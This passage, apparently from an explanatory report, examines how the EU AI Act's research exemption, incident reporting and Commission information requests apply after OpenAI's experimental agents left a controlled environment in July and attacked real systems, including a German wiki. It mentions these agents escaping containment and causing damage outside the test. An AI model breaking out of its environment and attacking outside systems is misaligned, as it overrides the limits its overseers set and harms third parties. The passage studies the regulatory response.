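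MLex (2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute as saying the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the July agents attacked real systems. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might also count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this doesn't give companies enough legal certainty.

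Küsters's reading fits the wording better, since OpenAI had not chosen to test its agents on the outside world. But exempting a laboratory test is safe only if the test stays in the laboratory, so Uuk's reading is closer to the exemption's likely purpose. The exemption may not cover the whole attack in any case, because about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. If OpenAI was already offering that model in Europe in July, it is hard to describe it as not yet on the market.

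OpenAI has reported a different case. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says it is unclear which obligation the company was meeting. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets a deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm, but no obvious deadline for a model that misbehaves without causing measurable damage.

In October the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that such requests cover, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web points out that the Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer or for giving misleading answers. So a company could be fined even if the exemption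 protects the test itself.

Lawyers also disagree about how much the Commission could do after an investigation. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are its strongest power. The Act does allow the Commission to ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine the company if it refuses, but a fine doesn't stop people from downloading a model that is still available.

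As of 6 December 2026, the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. Each company could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but a spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.
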